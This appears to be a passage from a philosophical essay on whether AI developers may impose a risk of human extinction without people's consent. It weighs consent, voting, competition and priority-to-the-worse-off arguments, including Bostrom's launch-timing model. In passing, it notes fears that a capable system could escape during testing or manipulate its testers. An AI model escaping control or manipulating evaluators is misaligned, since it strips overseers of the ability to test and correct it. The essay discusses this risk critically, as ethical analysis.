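Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, takes this as a reason not to apply the medical rule of informed consent to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, predicts "a society of stalemates", in which you could stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. A weaker rule would leave some people unable to opt out, and Hansson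 thinks it would no longer count as informed consent.

The stalemate would be much less severe if the veto covered only credible risks of killing everyone. People could still drive and heat their homes. They could also keep much of what they want from AI, if the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is right. He argued on the podcast Triggernometry (2026) that "narrow" systems, each built for one job such as working out how proteins fold, could deliver the medical benefits without superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any person. But requiring everyone's agreement is too strict even for extinction risks, because one person could then block a mission to deflect an asteroid if the mission had a small chance of making things worse.

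People who use AI models can accept a risk only for themselves. Hundreds of millions do use them, and many have accepted a company's terms and conditions, which may count as agreement, but a system that killed everyone would also kill people who never signed up. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are in fact "the subjects of an experiment being conducted across society".

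Yampolskiy also calls AI development an experiment and asks whether eight billion people agree to it. His technical work suggests that they could not give informed consent even if someone asked them, because they would not know what they were agreeing to. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system, which by definition is smarter than any person. On another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he added that nobody understands how such systems reach their decisions either, since their internals are an enormous table of numbers that researchers can interpret only in small parts.

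This asks too much of informed consent. A patient needs to know how likely she is to die and what she stands to gain, but she doesn't need to predict each movement of her surgeon's hands. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions about AI can beat chance. He also says that he could foresee losing to a stronger chess player without foreseeing the player's moves, and he expects humanity to lose to AI in the same way. He explained on The Great Simplification that his often-quoted estimate of a more than 99% chance of extinction from AI stands for the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence, rather than for a measured probability. If he is right that control is impossible, people already know enough to refuse consent.

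A more serious obstacle is that developers have no reliable probability to disclose. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* describes a related problem: some AI systems can change how they work after a person has agreed to use them, so she cannot know what she has agreed to. It adds that similar ignorance exists in other settings where people do seem able to consent. Marriage is probably one such setting. People can knowingly accept an uncertain future, but they usually accept it for themselves and can often leave if it goes badly. To ask the public honestly for consent, developers would have to admit that informed estimates of the risk range from negligible to overwhelming, and that nobody could withdraw afterwards.

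A company would also have to ask permission before testing, because by the time of release it would already have imposed part of the risk. Yampolskiy points out that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system could escape during the tests. Häggström has the same concern about models that might manipulate the people testing them.

### What people would have agreed to

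A company can't ask everyone for consent, so it might claim that reasonable people would have agreed. Social contract theories often rely on this kind of hypothetical consent. Hansson objects that the long debate over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* produced no single rule for choosing under risk that everyone in an imagined original agreement would adopt.

The launch case has the same difficulty. A 20-year-old who maximises her expected years would agree to a launch at any risk up to 25%. Another 20-year-old, who compares only the worst outcomes, would refuse any risk, because a launch might leave her with nothing, while she is guaranteed 60 years without one. The 79-year-old has one year to lose and 20 to gain, so if she maximises her expected years, she should agree even at a 95% risk. A developer who says that all of them would agree has decided for them how to gamble with their lives,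 which is one of the main decisions that consent leaves to each person.

Hypothetical consent becomes more plausible as the risk falls. If the risk were one in a million, a 20-year-old would give up about half an hour of expected life in exchange for 20 more years. Only someone who reasoned strictly from the worst case would still refuse, and the same reasoning would make it hard to justify crossing a road. Hypothetical consent can therefore excuse very small risks with large benefits for everyone exposed, but it can't justify a 10% risk over the objections of people who reason differently.

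### Voting on the risk

Häggström holds that AI companies need collective, democratically legitimate consent rather than the consent of each individual. Extinction risk is only one of his reasons. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects havoc in every part of the labour market, so going ahead without a clear mandate seems to him an injustice against everyone. A mandate would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk, and in 2025 he found neither.

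Polls are a poor substitute for consent, but they are evidence against the claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk. Häggström reads them as showing that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites a Vox report from September 2023 on Americans' opposition to AI smarter than humans, and a Time report from February 2025 that the British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does. Both reports are old for such a fast-moving subject. More importantly, people can want stricter rules or a slower race and still accept a small risk for a large enough benefit. To find out how much risk people accept, a pollster would have to state both the risk and the benefit, such as a 1% chance that everyone dies in exchange for 20 more years of life. The poll would also have to include many people outside rich Western countries.

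Some advocates of faster AI development doubt that collective consent makes sense. In an online exchange, one of them asked whether society had ever consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. It hadn't, but no small group was in a position to ask for its consent, whereas a handful of companies now decide whether to build the most advanced AI. His opponent proposed having a hundred randomly chosen English speakers spend several months reading and talking to experts, then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment to accept in return for faster progress. The advocate guessed that they would let development continue at roughly its current rate, perhaps a little slower and with more regulation. He doubted that a verdict for a pause would change his mind, because he thought that a few months was too short to master such a complex question and that people judging policy would not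 be reporting what they want for their own lives.

Those are reasonable doubts about a citizens' panel as a source of evidence, but consent isn't evidence about what is good for someone. A patient's refusal binds her surgeon even when she is mistaken about her own interests, and on a rights view the public's refusal might bind a developer in the same way.

It is hard to see how a majority vote could permit a 10% chance of killing people who voted no. Suppose the 100 people in the launch case vote 60 to 40 to go ahead. Majorities do impose risks of death on minorities, for instance when they approve a motorway or a nuclear power station, but the losing side in such a vote will almost certainly survive and can campaign to reverse the decision. After a failed launch, the 40 would be dead and could not campaign. Most rights views also limit what a majority may decide. The 60 could not, for example,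 vote to take a kidney from one of the 40. A vote might still permit an extinction risk no larger than the risks of death that ordinary public projects impose.

A vote would also exclude many of the people at risk. An election in the United States would include only about 4% of the people whom American companies put at risk, and even a worldwide vote would leave out children, who have the most years to lose. These difficulties apply mainly to a vote in favor of the launch. If a majority rejects it, the minority misses a benefit, but the majority has not wronged them unless they had a right to that benefit.

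### Expected benefit in place of agreement

Although universal consent is impossible, Hansson, like McCarthy, holds that people have a right against risk. The right is not absolute, so he asks what could override it. He first considers whether any greater benefit could, whoever receives it, and objects with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so a manager minimising expected deaths would send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse, to avoid infringing the repairman's rights.

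Requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers would forbid too much. Hansson could forbid a stranger to drive across Stockholm, because the drive does him no good. He therefore considers systems of risk-taking instead of single acts. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you by driving, and we both gain from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when I live beside a factory whose products you use and you live beside one whose products I use. But a system could benefit everyone and still leave one class with all the dangerous work and barely more than its members would have outside society. So Hansson also requires the system to be fair, and a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

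Applied literally, this condition could permit the launch at a 10% risk even if nobody has agreed, because everyone's expected lifespan would still rise and success would give everyone the same 20 extra years. In reality, the gains would be less even. A young farmer in a poor country might gain only two years because new treatments would reach her late. With 60 years to lose, she would benefit only if the risk were below about 3.2%, and even then she could object that others face the same danger for ten times the gain. Hansson's condition also requires an actual system to secure her share, so a company that only hopes its profits and medicines will spread does not meet it.

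The developer also cannot appeal to the argument that maximising expected benefit gives better results in the long run. Hansson accepts that argument for seat belts. If compulsory belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because there are enough accidents for chance variations to even out. He says this does not happen with a nuclear war. It does not happen with extinction either, because there are no later decisions to average over.

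In surgery, an expected benefit does not replace consent. Two patients have the same disease, and the same operation would give each a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of living 20 more years. One hears the odds and chooses surgery. The other comes in for a blood test, and the surgeon anaesthetises him and operates without asking. Both operations succeed. The surgeon has wronged only the second patient, although both had the same odds and gained the same amount.

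If a patient arrives unconscious and will die without surgery, doctors may operate without consent, acting on their best guess about what he would want. A developer could argue that he is in a similar position, since he cannot ask eight billion people and many of them will die of diseases that AI might cure. But most of those people can decide for themselves, and many would refuse. In the launch case, only the 79-year-old faces an emergency, while the 20-year-olds have decades to debate the matter. Her plight is a strong reason to help her, but it does not extend the emergency exception to the other 99 people. Hansson's condition works well for traffic, where asking everyone is impossible and each exposure is small. A large risk that society has years to discuss is more like surgery, where a fair share of the expected benefits is not enough without consent.

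In another online exchange, a critic of AI companies granted that people alive today might have good reason to accept some risk of extinction. But he called it a "deontological nightmare" for AI labs to impose that risk because they personally found it acceptable. (Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even if they produce the best results.) An advocate of acceleration replied that all moral decisions ultimately rest on what individuals find acceptable. He also rejected the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. He argued that speeding up AI would clearly benefit people alive now and that the impartial case for delay was weak, so acceleration was permissible if there were adequate safety measures.

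His first reply misses the point. Even if morality is a matter of personal conviction, a surgeon who follows his convictions is still cutting into somebody else's body. His second reply is stronger. Without a distinction between doing and allowing, holding back a technology that would save the 79-year-old may be as bad as killing her, and a developer who waits is no less culpable than one who launches. This position is coherent, but it rejects a distinction on which most rights views depend, so it gives people who hold those views no reason to think that the launch respects people's rights.

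### The competition defence

A developer might concede all of this and still say that his restraint would protect nobody. Yampolskiy says the labs reason that if one of them stops alone, others will replace it. He said on The Great Simplification that this makes sense in theory, and concluded that the United States and China must press all the leading labs to stop together. On Triggernometry he was much more critical of the national version of the argument, that China will build superintelligence if the West does not. He compared it to killing all your friends because somebody else might. The interviewer replied that AI would become a powerful weapon before it became uncontrollable, so a country that abstained could fall under its rivals' control. Yampolskiy accepted this for systems below human level, but said that beyond that level, an uncontrolled superintelligence leads to the same result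 whoever builds it.

On a rights view, a second wrongdoer does not excuse the first. If two gunmen are about to shoot the same man, neither may fire on the grounds that the other will. McCarthy's theory has more trouble with this case, because it measures a risk by how much worse it makes the victim's prospects. If a rival would otherwise launch an identical system on the same day, a company that launches makes nobody's prospects worse. But real competitors are not perfect substitutes. Suppose two companies each launch a system with an independent 10% risk of extinction. The combined risk is 19%, and either company could cut it to 10% by not launching.

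Häggström lists several likely motives for the race, including market incentives, confidence within companies that they can handle the danger, and the belief that someone else will do it. He rules out ignorance, since Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. Häggström compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. That explains the race, but he says an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He also quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which makes a company's decision to build something sound like an event beyond its control.

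A better defence is that a company would build AI more safely than its rival. Suppose the rival's system would carry a 20% extinction risk, and a more careful company could replace it with one that carries 10%. Everyone's chance of survival would rise from 80% to 90%, so even people who object to both launches have reason to prefer the safer one. But this defence works only if the careful company actually replaces its rival. If both systems are launched and the risks are independent, the total risk is 28%, compared with 20% if the careful company had stayed out.

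The industry's history suggests that newcomers often add to competition. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. All four companies can believe they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. One Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable wrote online that this work reduced existential risk on balance, but that there was around a 25% chance it was a horrible mistake. He also thought similar work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. If he is mistaken about his own work, the harm falls on people who never agreed to rely on his judgement.

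If competition is the reason a company keeps developing AI, the company should be willing to stop when its rivals do. In April 2026 Yampolskiy said that Amodei was on record as saying that Anthropic would pause if others slowed down. The defence requires at least this promise, which doesn't commit a company to do anything until its rivals slow down. That summer, some companies slowed down on their own. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said later that month that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Yampolskiy counts such pauses as a positive sign. He also counts a letter in which, by his account, perhaps 1,200 workers at leading labs asked the government to help create a way for them to slow down.

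The pauses show that competition leaves some room for restraint, so a company cannot cite it to excuse every risk it takes. But they were short and partial, and do not show that a company could stop for years without losing its place to a rival. For longer pauses, Häggström looks to strict regulation in the United States, followed soon by binding international agreements. He answers the objection about China by noting that its leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. A developer who sincerely regrets the race should welcome such rules, since lobbying against them helps create the pressure he uses as an excuse.

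## Priority to the worse off

A developer who has nobody's consent may still claim to be acting for the people who need AI most. In the launch case, the 79-year-old has one year left, and a successful launch would give her 21. Safety advocates assume that extinction would kill the worst off too, but anyone who gives priority to the worst off must also count what people like her could gain, and that may favour taking the risk.

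### Weighted well-being

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compare several ways of valuing policies that save lives. They write the priority view as a sum,

*W* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ),

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the well-being levels of the *n* people concerned. The function *g* always rises with well-being but rises more and more slowly, which mathematicians call strictly concave. The square root is an example. Raising someone from 25 units of well-being to 36 adds one to the sum, because the square root goes from 5 to 6. To add one by helping a person who already has 100 units, you would have to raise her to 121. So 11 units for the worse-off person count as much as 21 for the better-off one.

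Derek Parfit's "Equality and Priority" (1997) distinguished the priority view from a belief in equality. An egalitarian objects to the gap between people, whereas a prioritarian objects to how low somebody's level is, whether or not anyone else is higher. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. The two views disagree about cases where the better off lose something and nobody gains. If everyone who can see went blind, sighted and blind people would become equal, and an egalitarian would have to call that an improvement in one respect. Parfit called this problem for egalitarians the Levelling Down Objection. The priority view avoids it because *W* falls whenever somebody loses and nobody gains.

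Extinction therefore lowers *W*, and to that extent the safety advocates' premise is correct. But the premise is about the worst off in particular, and their deaths may lower *W* less than other people's. Adler and his co-authors use a simple single-period model in which each person either lives with a certain amount of wealth or dies. If death puts everyone at zero and *g* applies to how people actually fare, reducing a rich person's risk of death is worth more than reducing a poor person's by the same amount. Suppose a comfortable person has 100 units and a poor person has 25. With the square root as *g*, the comfortable person's death lowers the sum by 10 and the poor person's lowers it by 5. The square root reduces the ratio between the two losses from 4:1 to 2:1, but the comfortable person's death still counts for more.

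A prioritarian can avoid this result by measuring well-being over whole lives and using a steeper weighting, such as *g*(*w*) = −1/*w*. Suppose both people are 30 and would otherwise live to 70, and each year is worth one unit to the rich person and a quarter of a unit to the poor one. If they die now, the poor person's lifetime total is 7.5 units instead of 17.5, and the rich person's is 30 instead of 70. With −1/*w*, the poor person's death lowers the sum four times as much as the rich person's. With the square root, it still lowers the sum only half as much. So whether extinction is especially bad for the worst off depends on which priority view one holds.

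### Equality and common ruin

A group of 100 equally well-off people could face either of two threats. One is a 1% chance that they all die together. The other will certainly kill one of them, chosen at random. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is one and each person has a 1% chance of dying.

The priority formula ranks the threats equally, whether we apply it ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, we work out each person's expected well-being and then apply *g*. Everyone has a 99% chance of survival under either threat, so the sums match. Ex post, we apply *g* to people's well-being in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes. Under either threat, the result equals the value of 99 survivors and one victim. The utilitarian sum is also the same for both threats, as Adler and colleagues point out. So for a prioritarian who considers only the people now alive, extinction is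 exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

An egalitarian has a reason to prefer a 1% chance that all 100 people die to the death of one person. One death leaves the victim worse off than the 99 survivors, but if everyone lives or everyone dies, nobody ends up worse off than anybody else.

Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2009; a version appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2010) gives a formula with this implication. For each possible outcome, find the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then average those levels, weighted by probability. Suppose there are 100 people, living is worth 100 units and death zero, and inequality is measured by averaging the square roots of well-being and squaring the result. One certain death is then as good as everyone having (99 × 10 / 100)² = 98.01 units. A 1% chance that everyone dies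 averages 99 units, so it ranks higher. That chance could rise to 1.99% before the single certain death ranked higher, although almost two people would then die in expectation.

Fleurbaey argues that the common feeling that we should avoid a catastrophe for the whole population at all costs is attractive only because we worry that a catastrophe for one generation endangers the next ones. His calculation is already supposed to include everyone relevant, including future people if necessary. This explanation is reasonable, and it means that a special aversion to extinction must come from the value of future lives rather than from concern for the worst off.

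His formula also doesn't favour extinction over survival, because it favours common ruin only over alternatives with similar numbers of expected deaths. Most egalitarians also care about well-being as well as equality. Moreover, common ruin is unequal when whole lives are compared. In the launch case, a failed launch leaves everyone with no years to come, but the 20-year-olds have lived 20 years and the old woman has lived 79. If nobody launches, all 100 live to exactly 80. So an egalitarian who compares whole lives has a small extra reason to oppose the launch.

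A related conflict appears when people face independent risks. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that anyone who prefers to spread risk evenly must accept gambles on the number of deaths. If one of two people faces certain death and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Someone who rejects the even split to rule out two deaths leaves all the risk with one person. Keeney concludes that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with equity. The proof shows that fairness and fear of catastrophe are different concerns, but it doesn't by itself show that fairness favours a risk of extinction, which threatens everyone equally.

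Research on public attitudes does not settle which concern should prevail. In a 1982 follow-up, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, people compared the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks spread over a population, and most showed aversion to catastrophe. A 2016 literature review, *Catastrophe aversion*, found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. Some of this research concerns rail and road safety, and attitudes to those risks are a poor guide to what people think about human extinction.

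A prioritarian who thinks that 100 deaths together are worse than 100 separate deaths can apply a second concave function to the total for each outcome before averaging. Outcomes with many deaths then weigh more heavily. But Adler and colleagues show that when people's risks are independent, this change gives less weight to reducing a person's risk of death if she was already in great danger. It would be odd for someone who began with sympathy for the worst off to accept that.

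### Bostrom's case for launching

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed argument that priority to the worse off favours building AI sooner. His earlier work on the vast number of possible future people helped to found longtermism, but this paper considers only people who already exist. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and compares it instead with risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, he notes, and everyone now alive will join them within decades unless something changes. (Surgery also requires the patient's consent, which his paper does not discuss.)

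His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. If superintelligence ended ageing, people might die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

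(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. If a launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The paper allows for life after a launch to be better as well as longer. If each later year were worth two present ones, the 60 years would count as 120, and the limit would rise to 67%.

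A developer could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk falls by a constant fraction each year, Bostrom's equations imply that the best moment to launch is when it has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If the risk shrinks by 5% a year, *r* is about 0.051, and the best time to go ahead is when the risk has fallen to 32%. That means waiting almost nine years if the risk starts at 50%. If it starts at 20%, it is best to go ahead at once. If the risk shrinks by 20% a year, it is best to wait until it is about 10%.

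More elaborate versions shift these dates. Valuing distant years less generally lengthens the delay, and so does assuming that each extra year adds less to a life than the one before. Assuming a large improvement in the quality of life shortens it. He also assumes that safety researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. If so, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He does not recommend a policy, partly because a badly designed pause could move the work into secret or military programmes.

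He applies the priority view by asking who would gain from a launch. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for better odds. He argues that if these people's interests count for more, the best launch date is earlier than if everyone's interests count equally. This argument relies on the same feature of the priority formula that weakened the premise about extinction. If a poor person's death subtracts less from the sum because her life contains less well-being, then the formula also permits a greater risk to her for the sake of a better life.

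Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years to lose on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Among people alive today, the average gap in remaining years is much smaller because of the age difference, but it still favours the rich.

The claim that the poor have more to gain is harder to defend. It assumes that the benefits reach them, and the paper leaves most questions about who would benefit outside its scope. Suppose a poor woman with 30 years left would get only five more, because the best treatments never reach her country. A launch raises her life expectancy only if the risk is below 1 − 30/35, or about 14%. If a rich man with 40 years left would get the full 1,400 years, he gains at any risk below 97%. Then the prioritarian argument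 favours waiting until somebody has secured the poor woman's share. The paper's argument is stronger for the old and the sick in rich countries, who would probably receive a cure if one existed.

### Four ways of counting a lifespan

How long a person lives may itself affect how well off they are. If so, the priority view needs a way to count length of life, and Bostrom considers four.

| What counts | Who is worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
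|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | People who will soon die | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total lifespan | People whose whole lives will be shortest | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | People who may die before 70 | Much later |

He rejects counting years already lived. Imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the younger has a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. If we count total lifespans, their claims are equal, which seems right. If we count the years remaining, the 20-year-old has the stronger claim, because he has only ten years left and the 10-year-old has twenty.

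If we count total lifespans, the worst-off people in rich countries may be those who are now around 80, provided life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates. Today's children can expect to benefit from many decades of medical progress, and a centenarian has already lived longer than most newborns will. Far more people are well below 80 than well above it, so on the whole this way of counting gives less weight to the young and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and he leaves the net effect open.

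On the "full cup" stance, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. This reverses the argument for speed. It removes much of the benefit of longer lives and makes the young the worse-off group, since they have not yet had their 70 years. The young would lose a great deal from a failed launch and the old almost nothing, so the people with the most to lose would also have the strongest claims. In the launch case, a strict cap at 70 permits no risk, because everyone will reach 70 without a launch. Success would therefore add nothing that counts, while each 20-year-old would lose 50 years if the launch failed.

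Bostrom thinks the stance confuses age with the problems that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He sees no reason why a year should lose its value because 70 others came before it, if AI restored youthful health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Many old people therefore value staying alive even when they are ill.

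That is good evidence against the claim that later years are worthless, but prioritarians can take a milder view. They can accept that a healthy year at 90 is worth as much to the person living it as a year at 30, and still hold that people who have not yet had 70 years should come first. If years after 70 count for one-tenth as much as earlier ones, with no other weighting, the tolerable risk in the launch case falls from 25.2% to about 3.8%. The choice between these ways of counting therefore matters more than Bostrom's general claim that the priority view favours an earlier launch.

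### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, who demands collective consent before any such launch, finds the argument abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that it leaves out future generations. The paper he criticizes openly leaves them to later work, but Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions. He worries that policymakers and AI executives will use the calculation without its qualifications. That concern is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument fails for people alive now.

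His second objection concerns how the argument treats living people. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks she would find it absurd to be asked. One could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but he calls this paternalism, and he rejects a paternalism that offers longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

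The force of this objection depends on what well-being is. If people are better off when their preferences are satisfied, a calculation that counts only healthy years measures the wrong thing. An old woman may care more about her grandchildren's survival than about her own extra decades. Bostrom discusses this example and replies that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. He allows that on a priority view they could slightly favour waiting, because the old people whose interests get extra weight tend to care about people younger than themselves. But his reply leaves out any wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died. Häggström has that wish, and a priority view that measures well-being by preferences would have to count it.

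A reader raised another objection online, based on a footnote under which the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, the 97% limit applies equally to a machine that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% about 1,400 years each. That averages 42 years per person across the whole population, slightly more than the present 40. Nearly everybody would call this mass murder. The reader added that everyone dying would be even worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

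In his reply, the paper's author said that the simple model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may differ from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same by some measure. Some egalitarians object to a lottery's extremely unequal outcomes, even though everyone has the same chance.

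The appeal to equality is a preference for everyone sharing the same fate over some people dying while others live. Someone who finds it persuasive can judge launching an AI with a 97% chance of killing everyone to be better than holding a lottery certain to kill 97% of people. The prioritarian formula ranks the two equally, so a prioritarian who condemns the lottery must also condemn the launch. The distinction between killing and allowing progress doesn't help the developer much either, because launching a system that kills everyone is an act. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the 97% as a moral limit, even if he denies doing so.

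Other readers complained that the model compares superintelligence with a future in which people go on dying as they do now. Direct research on ageing, or narrower AI tools, might lengthen lives without a similar risk. The paper does suggest that delaying a launch for 50 years might make sense if people could foresee a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years. But it does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so its results provide little evidence about whether superintelligence is the best way to help the old and the sick.

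The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One online critic warned that a small group could control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude, which the critic considered worse than death and increasingly probable. If such lives were worse than death, a prioritarian would have to give them more weight than the deaths in a failed launch. Adding this outcome would lower the tolerable risk, by an amount that depends on its probability and on how steeply the weighting rises for the worst lives.

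### Priority in the launch case

Without any weighting, a launch is permissible at a risk of up to 25.2%. Giving priority to the worse off can lower or raise this limit. In the first case, priority applies to whole lifetimes, the launch is judged ex post by its outcomes, and the value of a lifetime is the square root of its length. If nobody launches, everyone lives to 80. If the launch succeeds, everyone lives to 100. If it fails, 99 people die at 20 and one at 79.

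| | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|
| No launch | 100 × √80 ≈ 894.4 |
| Launch succeeds | 100 × √100 = 1,000 |
| Launch fails | 99 × √20 + √79 ≈ 451.6 |

The launch is permissible when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 + *p* × 451.6 ≥ 894.4, which gives a maximum tolerable risk of about 19.3%. This is lower than before because the 20 years that success adds come at the end of a long life, where they count for less than the earlier years that failure takes away.

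Now count only the years remaining, judge the launch ex ante by each person's prospects, and use −1/*w*. Without a launch, the sum is −99/60 − 1/1 = −2.65. With one, each 20-year-old can expect 80 × (1 − *p*) years and the old woman 21 × (1 − *p*), so the sum is

−(99/80 + 1/21) / (1 − *p*) ≈ −1.285 / (1 − *p*).

This is at least −2.65 when *p* is at most about 51.5%. A prioritarian who reasons this way would permit a launch even if it were slightly more likely than not to kill everyone.

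The old woman accounts for the whole increase. Without her, the limit would be 25%, because each 20-year-old gains expected years only if the risk is below that. On this weighting, a small amount of extra time counts 3,600 times as much for someone with one year left as for someone with 60. At a 51.5% risk, the 99 young people lose about 2,100 expected years in total, while she gains about nine.

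The two calculations differ in what they count, when they apply the weighting and how steep it is. Changing these one at a time shows what each contributes.

| What counts | Weighting applies to | Square root | −1/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetimes | Outcomes | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| Whole lifetimes | Prospects | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Years remaining | Outcomes | 13.7% | 0% |
| Years remaining | Prospects | 25.6% | 51.5% |

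A steeper weighting can favour either side, depending on whether it applies to outcomes or prospects. Applied to outcomes, it makes the view more cautious, because the worst-off people are the victims of a failed launch. If *w* is years remaining and the weighting function is −1/*w*, failure leaves everyone at zero, where the weighted loss is infinite, so no risk is acceptable. When the weighting applies to prospects, the worst-off person is the one who expects least without a launch. If we count years remaining, that is the old woman, and a steeper weighting favours her. If we count whole lifetimes, everyone expects 80 years, so nobody has priority and a steeper weighting hardly changes the limit on acceptable risk.

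Fleurbaey gives a reason to doubt the strict figures for outcomes. He argues that when everyone shares the same fate, no inequality justifies more caution than people would choose for themselves, so he faults the ordinary ex post formula for overriding their preferences. His own formula, applied to whole lifetimes with the square root, sets the limit at about 25.1%. But this defence of individual choice assumes that people want to maximise their expected well-being, which isn't true of a 20-year-old who would refuse to risk 60 secure years for 20 more.

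There is also reason to doubt the 51.5% figure, because it counts only the years people have left. On that measure, a 79-year-old billionaire with one year to live is worse off than a poor 20-year-old, even though he has had a long and comfortable life. Whole lifetimes seem a better measure of who is worse off. A prioritarian who uses them will find the launch wrong at any risk above about 25%, and at a much lower risk if she applies a steep weighting to outcomes.

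These limits depend on the modest gain of 20 years. If everyone is instead like Bostrom's average person, who has lived about 30 years and has 40 left, and success adds 1,400 years to the 30 already lived, the limits are much higher. When priority applies to whole lifetimes and to outcomes, the tolerable risk is about 91% on the square root and 42% on −1/*w*. Even 42% is far above Ord's estimate of one in ten for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. So a prioritarian who expects gains that large and counts only people alive today may have to permit a launch that most safety advocates would condemn.

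## Justifying the risk to each person

A prioritarian adds up everyone's weighted gains and losses, so other people's gains may outweigh the losses of a 20-year-old who objects to the launch. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether the launch is wrong depends on whether the developer could justify it to her. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement.

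The test compares objections one person at a time. People may reject a principle only on their own behalf, so they cannot appeal to a group's combined losses or to the total amount of good. They must also be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that I have to withdraw my objection to a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden somebody else more. The right principle is therefore the one whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any alternative, which makes contractualism a strict non-aggregative view.

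Contractualism avoids the stalemate that individual vetoes would cause, because the developer doesn't have to ask anyone. It also differs from Rawls's theory, in which people choose principles without knowing who they are. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the 100 people in the launch case, and wanted to maximise her expected years, would accept a risk of up to 25.2%, the same limit as for summed years. On Scanlon's view, people know their own circumstances. The old woman knows she is 79 and can reject a principle because of what it does to people in her position.

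People can object to more than a loss of well-being. A person who loses out under a racist rule for sharing benefits can reject it because it fails to respect her, even if a lottery would have left her with just as little. A 20-year-old might object to the way a developer gambles with her life as well as to the odds. Scanlon denies that intentions bear directly on whether an act is permissible, so the developer cannot defend the launch by saying he meant well.

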